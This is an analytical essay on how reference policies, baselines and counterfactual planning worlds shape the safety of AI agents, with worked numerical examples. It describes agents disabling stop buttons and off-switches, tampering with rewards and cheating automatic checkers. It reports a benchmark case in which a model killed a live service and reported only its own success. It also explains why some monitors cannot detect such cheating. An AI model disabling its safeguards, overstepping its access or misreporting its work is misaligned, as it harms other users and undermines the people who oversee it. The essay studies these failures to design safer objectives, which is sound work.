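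*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI that can be asked about worlds in which its output has no effect. The paper warns that if the imagined premise contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. As a safeguard, it suggests having a second copy of the system judge whether publishing the first copy's answer would cause harm.

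### What the imagined optimum costs in the real world

If each plan's reward in the planning world is within ε of its real reward, the plan that scores best there earns at most 2ε less real reward than the best available plan. The error can reach 2ε because the planning world can overstate the chosen plan's reward by ε and understate the best plan's by the same amount. This guarantee is of little use in counterfactual planning, where designers deliberately change facts that greatly affect the reward of some plans, so ε is large.

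For example, an interlock agent running a chemical plant plans as though it will always be there to watch the reactor, so it has no reason to leave the reactor in a state that is safe without supervision. If someone presses the stop button, the no-op may be as dangerous there as it is for a car on a highway. Holtman mentions a prepared shutdown policy as a more advanced alternative.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found a similar trade-off in two small tests. In one, the agent could disable its off-switch, and in the other, it could drink whisky, which made its later movements random. Algorithms that ignored interference with their actions left the switch alone but drank the whisky, because they learned as though they would stay in control. Algorithms that took interference into account avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An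 algorithm can pass both tests only if its designers can choose which kinds of interference to treat as part of the environment.

If an oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, the error once people do read it is easy to calculate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. But a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Across all the companies, perfect forecasts of the unread case have a mean squared error of about 19 once people read them.

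### Learning the reward that a safe policy would have produced

Agents that learn their reward from people while pursuing it can influence what they learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, prevent this by fixing a default policy and asking what the agent would have learned under it. They compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message contains no information about what the other would have been. In symbols:

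P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h)

Here π is the default policy, μ the environment and h a possible history. The sum runs over all histories, and none of its terms depends on what the agent actually does.

They tested the idea in a gridworld where an agent asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. If banker is right, reaching the money earns 10. If doctor is right, reaching the stethoscope earns 1. Each move costs 0.1. The default policy walks to the mother, so the right career is the one she would name:

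| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Its reward for the right career | Counterfactual agent | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother: banker, father: doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both: doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
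| Both agree, career unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the second case, the ordinary agent avoids the question because the answer would commit it to the career with the lower reward, but the counterfactual agent gains nothing by avoiding the question.

These scores depend on the default policy. If it walked to the father instead, doctor would be the right career in the first case, and the ordinary agent's 9.5 would become −0.5. In the third case, the ordinary agent would earn the full 5.2. The experiment is good evidence that the method removes the incentive to manipulate learning, but designers can't use it to decide whose answer should count.

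In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe a general version. The agent receives reward for its real actions according to the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed safe policy. If, among other assumptions, the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, the agent's only remaining reason to influence its real reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one. That could still be harmful, for example if the agent forcefully interrogated people about their preferences.

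The safe policy resembles an inaction baseline and shares some of its weaknesses. Suppose the agent's real behaviour reveals a flaw in its reward function and people correct the flaw. Under the safe policy the flaw would never have appeared and nobody would have corrected it, so the agent may ignore the correction. Holtman's input-terminal agent adopts any update at the next step, regardless of what prompted it. But it never plans for updates, so it may use up resources that its next goal will require. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that anticipates updates but plans as if its learning process will never change, which leaves people free to replace that process if it causes trouble.

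### Fixing the natural behaviour of one variable

Path-specific objectives apply a similar idea to any variable the agent should not use as a means to an end. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a variable delicate if designers can't easily say what it should be and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent chooses action a to maximize:

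expected reward( a, Z under a default action )

The calculation includes every effect of an action a except those that work through the delicate variable Z. It treats Z as if the agent had taken the default action. Impact measures discourage any change to a variable, whatever the reason, whereas this objective only removes the incentive to change Z on purpose.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent that plans with the person's position fixed as "on the path" calculates that the short way earns nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent updates the fixed position and takes the short way.

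This reference can be misspecified too. If designers wrongly assumed a 20% chance that the person would leave the path without help, the short way would be worth 2 on average. The agent would then prefer the short way and keep trying it even though it is blocked.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give three ways to set Z. Designers can simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, write a rule for how Z normally changes, or keep Z at its current value. Counterfactual reward learning is an example of the first option. The last is close to what Holtman's input-terminal agent does with the signal from its terminal.

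They compared all three in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where the users' preferences were the delicate variable. The choice of reference mattered little in this system, since over 100 runs all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without much loss of accuracy. Simulating a policy, in this case one that recommended articles at random, did slightly better than the other two.

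Preferences still drifted with every method, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Even purely random recommendations changed their preferences. Removing an agent's incentive to influence a variable makes the agent safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that unintended influences on it rarely do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that stability is hard to prove.

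### Experiments up to 2026

Holtman's 2021 paper bases its argument on diagrams, and the simulations of the earlier input-terminal design serve as illustrations. Most other tests are on a similar scale. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a gridworld agent with an ordinary stop button learned to take a detour to disable it. In a modified version, pressing the button moved the agent into a virtual world where it still seemed to stand on its rewarding square while its real position changed. That agent learned to stay where it was. This method requires giving the agent false observations after a press, whereas Holtman's changes only the simulation the agent uses for planning.

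*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) used two simple games to study path-specific objectives and a monitor that replaces unsafe policies with a safe reference policy. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tested a different approach, which builds goals that lead agents to accept updates. In its gridworld, agents with these goals learned to accept shutdown and performed about as well as other agents when no updates could arrive.

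Work from 2026 extends the theory more than it adds evidence for Holtman's designs. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) adapts Langlois and Everitt's model to drones with only partial information. It separates the action a drone's policy proposes from the one the drone takes after a supervisor intervenes. None of these experiments runs one of Holtman's planners on a large learned model of the real world, where model errors and people's reactions would matter most.

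In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the Scientist AI proposal further. They draw on earlier work on counterfactual oracles, but apply the separation during training, so that the effects of the system's answers never serve as a reward. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof depends on preparing the training data so that the system treats what people say as evidence about the world. They specify requirements for this step but do not give a finished algorithm.

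## One decision under all four objectives

Suppose an agent must finish a computing job by midnight on a server where three other people's jobs are running. It can wait until the server is quieter, which misses the deadline and earns a proxy reward of 0. It can run the job normally, which earns 6, or fast, which earns 8. It can also kill the other users' jobs to free their memory, which earns 10. The proxy leaves out the harm to the other users, which is 100.

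The numbers are made up, but real agents face this choice. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClashBench*, gave 17 models tasks that needed something an existing task was already using, such as memory, a network port or a meeting room. They checked separately whether the agent finished its own task and whether the existing one survived. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its task and the existing one failed. In one run, a user asked GPT-5.5 to start training a model on a graphics processor. GPT-5.5 found a live service using the processor, shut the service down, and reported only that training was running.

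### With a KL penalty or a quantilizer

Suppose the reference policy is an accurate model of what people do with such jobs, and that people kill other jobs once in 1,000 nights. A flawed reference puts this at once in 100 and lowers the probability of running fast to match. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. At β = 2:

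| Action | exp(r/2) | Accurate reference | Weight | Agent | Flawed reference | Weight | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.9% | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.8% |
| Run normally | 20.1 | 0.600 | 12.05 | 51.8% | 0.600 | 12.05 | 50.0% |
| Run fast | 54.6 | 0.199 | 10.87 | 46.7% | 0.190 | 10.37 | 43.0% |
| Kill jobs | 148.4 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.6% | 0.010 | 1.48 | 6.2% |

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top tenth of the reference policy's probability, ranked by reward. Killing jobs ranks first, and its entire reference probability of 0.001 fits in that tenth, so the quantilizer kills jobs 0.001/0.1 = 1% of the time and otherwise runs fast. With the flawed reference, it kills jobs 10% of the time, the most the 1/q bound allows.

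| Reference probability of killing jobs | KL penalty, β = 2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 6.2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 100% |

Since the harm is 100, these percentages are also the average harm per night. This average grows almost in proportion to the reference's error until the agent chooses to kill jobs a large share of the time.

Even with the accurate reference, the KL-regularized agent working nightly would kill jobs about 2.3 times a year, while people would do so about once in three years. A larger β lowers the agent's rate toward the human one but never below it, because killing jobs has the highest reward.

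The agent here knows the rewards in advance. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must learn them by repeatedly making the same kind of choice. The paper's algorithm applies the KL formula to optimistic reward estimates, which are near the top of the reward scale for actions it has seldom tried. If 10 is the top of the scale, optimism can't raise the estimate for killing jobs above its true value, but it does raise the estimates for the other actions. With high probability, the agent would therefore kill jobs no more often while learning than afterwards.

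### With an impact penalty

The baseline is now the number of other users' jobs that would still be running if the agent had done nothing, which is normally all three. The agent loses λ = 3 for each job by which the actual number differs from this baseline.

But suppose the agent also manages the server's memory, including while it waits. If it did nothing at all, all three jobs would crash. This is another case of unsafe inaction, and the baseline is then zero jobs.

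| Action | Other jobs left | Score, baseline of three jobs | Score, baseline of zero jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| Run normally | 3 | 6 | 6 − 9 = −3 |
| Run fast | 3 | 8 | 8 − 9 = −1 |
| Kill jobs | 0 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 |

The agent runs fast and harms nobody with the first baseline, but with the second it kills the jobs every time, causing a harm of 100.

A stronger penalty doesn't help, because with a baseline of zero jobs, raising λ only makes killing jobs outscore running fast by more. Penalizing only losses doesn't help either, because running fast would then score 8 and killing jobs would still score 10, since those jobs are already lost in the baseline.

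### With a planner

For the planner, suppose the administrator has installed a program that stops the agent when it tries to kill other jobs, before any job dies. This leaves the agent's own job mostly unfinished, for a reward of 2. The agent also has a fifth option, to disable the program and then kill the jobs, which earns 9 because the extra step takes time.

| Action | Planning world matches the real one | Planning world without the stop | Planning world without other users' jobs |
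|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run normally | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Run fast | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Kill jobs | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Disable the stop, then kill jobs | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| **Choice** | Disable the stop, then kill jobs | Kill jobs | Run fast |
| **Real result** | The three jobs die | The stop interrupts the agent | The job finishes and nobody is harmed |

An ordinary planner, whose planning world matches the real one, disables the stop. An agent whose planning world has no stop has no reason to spend time disabling it, as with Holtman's interlock agent. It tries to kill other users' jobs, and the real stop catches it. If the planning world has no other users' jobs, looking for jobs to kill only wastes time, so running fast is best.

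Removing the stop from the planning world also means it no longer deters the planner. If disabling the stop were harder and earned only 7, an ordinary planner would run fast, since killing jobs would earn 2. The planner that ignores the stop would still try to kill the jobs, and only a working stop would prevent the harm. If the stop failed one time in twenty, the average harm would be 5, compared with zero for the ordinary planner.

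Holtman's limit on expected reward could act as a second safeguard. The planner without the stop expects a reward of 10, so a limit of 9 would halt it before it acted, but would still allow an agent that expects a reward of 8 for running fast to proceed. To set such a limit, designers would have to know roughly how much reward an honest plan can earn.

Planning in a world without other users' jobs is safe here only because running fast happens not to disturb those jobs. Suppose the agent could also claim all of the server's memory, which would earn 9 on an empty server. The agent would choose that option and crash the real jobs.

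### Proportional and abrupt changes

With a KL penalty or a quantilizer, the agent's probability of killing jobs scales with the reference's, so a tenfold error in the reference produces roughly ten times the harm, and a small error does little damage. An impact baseline or a planning world instead changes the actions' scores, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action. An error there doesn't affect the agent's choice until it gives another action the highest score, and then the agent switches completely.

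*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that an agent's choice is stable under small changes in reward when there is only one best action, but that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change can switch the choice from one to the other. The same reasoning applies to a baseline, since changing it changes the scores.

Suppose the agent with the impact penalty is unsure whether doing nothing would crash the three jobs. It gives this a probability p and pays for the expected difference from the baseline:

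score of running fast = 8 − 9p

score of killing jobs = 10 − 9(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

The two are equal at p = 7/18, or about 0.39. At 0.38 the agent runs fast and the harm is zero, and at 0.40 it kills the jobs and the harm is 100. If the jobs are in no danger, the agent's estimate of p can be as high as 0.38 without causing any harm. The KL-regularized agent does some harm even with an accurate reference. Abrupt sensitivity is therefore worse only when errors may be large enough to cross the threshold, but designers may not know where the threshold is.

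The contrast comes mainly from how the agent chooses, and much less from what kind of thing the reference is. An agent with an impact penalty could instead sample actions in proportion to exp(score), which is the best policy if it also earns a bonus for the entropy of its choices. Xu proves that such a policy changes smoothly, though the changes become steeper as the weight on the bonus falls. With a weight of 1, the agent's behaviour depends on the baseline as follows:

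| Jobs running in the baseline | Agent that takes the best action | Chance that the sampling agent kills jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Runs fast | 0.08% |
| 2 | Runs fast | 24% |
| 1 | Kills jobs | 99% |
| 0 | Kills jobs | Almost 100% |

Sampling removes the jump but leaves a steep rise, and it makes the agent less safe when the baseline is off by only one job.

Conversely, a KL penalty becomes nearly abrupt when β is small. At β = 0.2, the odds of killing jobs relative to running fast are multiplied by about 22,000. A reference probability of one in a million for killing jobs then becomes 10%, one in 100,000 becomes 52%, and one in 1,000 becomes 99%. These figures also assume that training can reach the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a model can't represent that policy, a small β drives the model toward a few high-reward outputs, and the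 formula no longer gives their probabilities.

The outcome also depends on how the developer samples from the trained model. According to *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026), deployed agents almost never just take the most likely output. Many use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to at least p and drops the rest. Applied to whole actions with p = 0.95, top-p sampling would rule out killing jobs under the accurate reference, because running normally and running fast already total 98.5%. Under the flawed reference they total only 93%, so killing jobs remains an option, at 6.2%. Language models apply top-p to tokens rather than whole actions, so a real agent's cutoff would be harder to predict.

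The example is also simpler than most real cases because it has only a few actions. An agent that always runs fast does so five times as often as the accurate reference, so its average harm is at most five times that reference's. If the agent could set its memory use to any value on a continuous scale, a smooth reference would give each exact value zero probability. Carey points out that a rule that always picks a single action then has no such guarantee, however sensible the action looks.

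### When the safe options are blocked

The example has a harmless action that earns nearly as much as the harmful one. In *ClashBench*, the existing task always gets in the way of the new one, and often blocks it completely. Suppose the other jobs hold so much memory that running normally and running fast both fail and earn 0, while the reference probabilities stay the same. This table gives the chance that the other users' jobs die:

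| Objective and reference | Agent's job can run | Other jobs block it |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, accurate reference | 0.6% | 13% |
| KL penalty, flawed reference | 6.2% | 60% |
| Quantilizer, accurate reference | 1% | 1% |
| Quantilizer, flawed reference | 10% | 10% |
| Impact penalty, baseline of three jobs | 0 | 100% |
| Impact penalty, baseline of zero jobs | 100% | 100% |
| Planner, accurate planning world | 100% | 100% |
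| Planner, no stop in the planning world | 0 if the real stop works | 0 if the real stop works |
| Planner, no other jobs in the planning world | 0 | 0 |

The KL-regularized agent becomes much more dangerous because killing jobs is now the only action with a high reward. The quantilizer's risk stays the same, since it depends on how the actions rank and not on the gaps between their rewards. With an impact penalty, the agent now kills the jobs even under the correct baseline, because doing so scores 10 − 9 = 1 and everything else scores 0. Any λ above 3.3 would prevent this, but designers who had tested λ = 3 only when the job could run would have seen no problem. The planner that imagines an empty server tries to run fast, which fails but harms nobody.

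Xie and colleagues argue that an agent in this position should explain the conflict and let the user decide. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone made the destructive behaviour less common but did not end it. In the server example, asking the user would earn no proxy reward, so neither the impact penalty nor any of the three planning worlds gives the agent a reason to ask. A reference policy can lead the agent to ask if people usually do so themselves. If people asked instead on the 20% of nights when they now wait, the KL-regularized agent with the accurate reference would ask 17% of the time when its job was blocked.

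## How reference choices are justified

In the server example, the reference largely determines whether the other users' jobs survive, and each reference is given. In practice, designers have to choose a reference and defend it. They usually argue that it is safe, that it is what would happen by default, that it is a reasonable prior belief, or that it is readily available and keeps training stable. All four can be good reasons, but they support different conclusions.

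### The reference is safe

1. The reference policy rarely causes serious harm.
2. The objective keeps the agent close to the reference policy.
3. An agent that stays close to such a policy rarely causes serious harm either.
4. Therefore the agent is safe.

The weak point is premise 3. "Rarely" describes samples from the reference policy, but an optimizer favours outputs that earn reward, and the harmful outputs may be concentrated among those. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 pass an automatic check, and 10 of those pass by cheating. The model cheats 1% of the time. With a reward of 1 for passing, the KL-regularized optimal policy keeps the reference's proportions among the programs that pass. At β = 0.1, this policy passes almost every time, so it cheats about 10% of the time.

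A reference policy should be judged by the rate of harm among the outputs that the reward favours. Designers can estimate this rate by sampling from the reference and checking only the highest-scoring outputs. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, finding no disasters in 1,000 random decisions from the reference still allows a disaster rate of up to 30%, but finding none in 1,000 decisions from the top 1% by reward lowers that limit to about 0.3%. Designers would need about 100,000 samples but only 1,000 checks. Under a KL penalty, they would have to weight each output by exp(r/β). When β is small, a few outputs carry nearly all the weight, and the sample may miss a rare exploit that scores higher than everything in it.

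The check must also use information that the reward doesn't contain. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training with an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If two situations differ only in which accepted answers are correct, they produce identical training records, including every verdict, probability and gradient. A monitor that sees only this record therefore can't tell whether the model is cheating, and a correction based only on it can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy has the same limitation, since it uses only the policy and the checker.

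A single round of checks before training may not be enough. Moya and colleagues show that cheating can reinforce itself, because cheating answers influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness and using the results to adjust the updates. In their language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this trend.

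Defenders of the safety argument can therefore repair it by strengthening premise 1 to require that harm be rare even among the outputs the reward favours, and that auditors keep checking as the agent changes. They could also use a very large β. In the model in *Rate or Fate?*, training then settles near the reference's share of wrong answers, but the agent improves very little.

### The reference is what would happen by default

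1. An agent should answer for the changes it causes, not for what would have happened anyway.
2. Those changes are the differences between the actual outcome and the default outcome.
3. Therefore an impact penalty should compare the outcome with the default, whether or not the default is good.

Krakovna (posting as Vika) defended this view in 2020 by distinguishing what happens by default from what should happen. Adam Shimi, who had raised the question in a comment, felt there was a difference between inaction that kills someone and inaction that doesn't. Krakovna answered that the word "killing" already implies responsibility, and suggested checking whether the intuition still holds when the case is described as someone dying while the agent does nothing. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

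The rewording doesn't help much in the driving case. If a pedestrian dies while a driver does nothing, the driver is responsible, because driving was the driver's job. Turner's proposed substitute for the no-op was meant to help encode "what should happen normally", which reintroduces the norm. Lindner and colleagues also combine the two ideas by defining the baseline as the result of a "default" or "safe" policy, then arguing that it should be safe and that inaction often isn't.

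Theories of harm have the same difficulty. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make this precise by comparing the actual outcome y with the outcome y* that a default action would have produced:

harm = Σ P( y* | what happened ) · max( 0, U(y*) − U(y) )

U measures how good an outcome is for the person, and the sum is over all outcomes that could have happened under the default. The agent maximizes U − λ · harm, which has the same form as an impact penalty that counts only losses.

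Comparing treatments with a default can reveal harm that survival rates alone do not. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment causes no harm. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because one patient in ten would have lived untreated but dies from the treatment.

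Changing the default can change whether an action counts as harm. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If Alice has no obligation to Bob, the default is to give nothing, and she has not harmed him. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. Alice keeps the clubs in both cases, but she owes them to Bob only in the second, and a model of causes and effects doesn't contain that obligation. In Premise 2, the default is therefore stated as a plain fact when it may depend on a norm.

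Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome with utility below the default and an alternative would have caused a better one. Their definition of causation also covers some outcomes that would have happened anyway. They object to a default action because nobody who takes it can do harm. If the default is to follow the guidelines, a doctor who does so and prescribes a drug that causes a severe, very rare allergic reaction would not count as harming the patient. Richens and colleagues handle a similar case by choosing no treatment as the default.

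The two approaches can disagree, as in an example from Beckers and colleagues. An automated car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less severely than the collision would have. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the vehicle. Steering into the fence leaves him better off than doing nothing would have, but below a default utility of 1. Beckers and colleagues call this harm, but not strict harm, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob insists that he could have avoided both the fence and the collision if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the harm is strict.

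Neither paper gives a general method for choosing the default. Both present the flexibility as an advantage, because it makes people who disagree say which default they mean. Designers of impact measures can similarly fix a default in advance, such as never deploying the agent, and use it to stop the agent from interfering with events it didn't cause. This is a good reason to use that default when deciding which effects to attribute to the agent, but it doesn't show that staying near the default is safe.

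### The reference is a reasonable prior belief

1. Before anyone gives feedback, a pretrained language model is a reasonable belief about what text to write.
2. The reward is evidence about which texts people want.
3. Bayes' rule is the right way to combine a prior belief with evidence.
4. KL-regularized training approximates Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior.
5. Therefore the pretrained model is a suitable reference.

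*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the optimum as a Bayesian posterior. In the formula for the optimum, π_ref(y) is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for y, and dividing by Z gives the posterior, or updated belief. Suppose the reference writes polite replies 80% of the time and rude ones 20%. Readers accept a polite reply with probability 0.9 and a rude one with probability 0.1, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. At β = 1, the weights are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the optimum is polite 97% of the time. This is the probability that a reply from the reference is polite, given that a reader accepted it. Training then approximates this posterior with the closest distribution that the network can represent, which is called variational inference.

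Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty would be needed even if the reward were perfect, because without it the model would collapse onto a single text. They also point out that methods that match a target distribution without maximizing reward get comparable results, while maximizing reward without matching a distribution degrades the text. They conclude that the penalty works because it makes the model match a distribution.

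Critics call it a hack to penalize a model for moving away from its original distribution. They argue that someone who wants the shortest path through a maze has no use for a range of fairly short paths. Designers who want ten varied answers can reward variety directly, and web text is not an obvious standard for how answers should vary. On this view, the penalty is useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to remain accurate.

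One reply is that this depends on the model's purpose. A system that predicts the weather should spread its probability over several outcomes, so staying close to the data is part of the goal. Another reply is that web text may already roughly match what people want, so the reward only has to correct it and needs to be accurate only for similar text. This second reply is plausible, but it relies on the safety justification, because it assumes that the reference keeps the model to outputs for which the reward is accurate. A good fit to web text is not evidence for that assumption.

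The Bayesian interpretation also depends on β. Bayes' rule counts each piece of evidence once, but at β = 0.1 the update is the same as if ten independent readers had accepted the reply. The chance of a rude reply falls from 2.7% to less than one in ten billion. Resetting the reference after each round also counts the same evidence more than once. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts their result but doubts that it covers early stopping, which often does about as well as an explicit penalty.

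Even if the Bayesian reading is correct, it justifies having a prior but not any particular one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes this easier to see because its modified reward prevents collapse without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty to that reward would only keep the model near its reference, so the case for a particular reference rests entirely on premise 1. A pretrained model is good evidence of what people write but much weaker evidence of what an assistant should write.

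### The reference is at hand and keeps training stable

1. Training can break down when a policy changes too much.
2. A penalty for departing from a fixed policy limits the change.
3. Developers already have a copy of the starting model, and it can score any reply.
4. Therefore the copy is a practical reference.

When a reference is chosen for convenience, many different policies can serve. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which concerns agents that use websites, uses a "behavioral prior" as its reference, which may come from a language model, human knowledge or learned workflows. Its mathematical model requires only that the reference give every available action some minimum probability, and a uniform distribution would also do this.

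But stable training may not need this reference, or any other. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a number puzzle with GRPO. GRPO normally clips its updates, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value under the very recent version of the model that wrote the sample. When they made only one update per batch of samples, the two versions were identical, so clipping never took effect, and training collapsed after early gains. A small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, but ignoring replies to which the model already assigned very high probability did, without comparing the model to any other policy.

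The penalty in that test was small, however. Zhang and colleagues also found that a sufficiently strong KL penalty stabilized another training objective that otherwise collapsed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference worked better than gradually lowering β, even though both have the same optimum in each round if training converges. The reference can therefore help during training, apart from its effect on the optimum. But Rudner and colleagues showed that an overconfident reference can make training unstable, so stability has to be tested for each reference. Stability also doesn't measure harm, since a reference model that already cheats could stabilize training just as well as an honest one.

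### What each objective relies on

| Objective | Usual ground for the reference | What a safety claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized training | At hand and stable, sometimes a reasonable prior | Harm is rare among the replies that the reward favours |
| Quantilizer | Safe on average | Average harm is small enough to remain acceptable after division by q |
| Impact measure | What would happen by default | The default outcome is acceptable, and the penalty detects serious harm |
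| Counterfactual planner | Safe to plan as if a chosen fact were different | The real safeguards work, and the rest of the planning world is accurate |

The mismatch is clearest in language-model training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* justifies the KL penalty by pointing to errors in the reward model, which is a safety reason, but the main argument for the usual reference is that developers already have it. To support the safety claim, they would need to check how the reference policy behaves where the reward is wrong.

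For quantilizers, the reason given for choosing a reference distribution supports the claim made about it. *Embedded Agency* requires a distribution whose average error is below some limit c. Designers choose an acceptable risk r and keep the top fraction q = c/r of the distribution, so a limit of 0.001 and an acceptable risk of 0.05 give q = 0.02. The difficulty is finding evidence that the average error is below c.

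A counterfactual planner fits the four grounds least well. The world it plans in is deliberately false, so that world is neither the default nor a belief. Designers justify changing the fact by pointing to the incentives this removes, and they justify the rest of the model as an accurate belief about the world.

### Swapping equally justified references

One way to test a justification is to replace the reference with another that satisfies it equally well. If the conclusion changes, the original conclusion depended on a property that the justification left out, and designers need evidence for that property too.

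Suppose two reference policies each cause a disaster once in 1,000 actions, but the disasters are the highest-scoring actions under one and the lowest-scoring under the other. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster 10% of the time with the first reference and never with the second. The claim that an agent is about as safe as its reference is false for the first, but the quantilizer's actual guarantee, that expected harm is at most 100 times the reference's, holds for both.

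The default for a driving system could be that it was never installed, or that it is installed but does nothing. Only the second ends in a crash, so calling a baseline a default doesn't establish that staying near it is safe.

In ordinary statistics, people who start with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. In KL-regularized training, the reward plays the role of evidence, but it outweighs the prior only when β is small, which means trusting the reward more. Between replies with equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the prior's ratio of probabilities whatever the value of β. Two language models may predict ordinary text equally well while one gives a rare, dangerous reply a thousand times the probability that the other does. As long as the reply stays rare, almost all of this difference carries over to the optimal policy. Swapping one model for the other as the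 reference would therefore change a conclusion about rare harm, even though a conclusion about fluent text could survive.

Some conclusions do pass, as in the simulated recommender that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt studied, where all three references gave similar results.

The test can also fail because of the reward. The correcting reward in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, for example, fits only one reference. Suppose designers want two kinds of answer equally often, and the reference gives them 80% and 20% of the time. The right reward corrects this to an even split, but if the designers switch to a reference that is already even, the same reward produces 20% and 80%. They would have to refit the reward before blaming the new reference. Two nearly identical models will almost always give the same result, so a useful pair should differ in some way that the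 justification doesn't mention.
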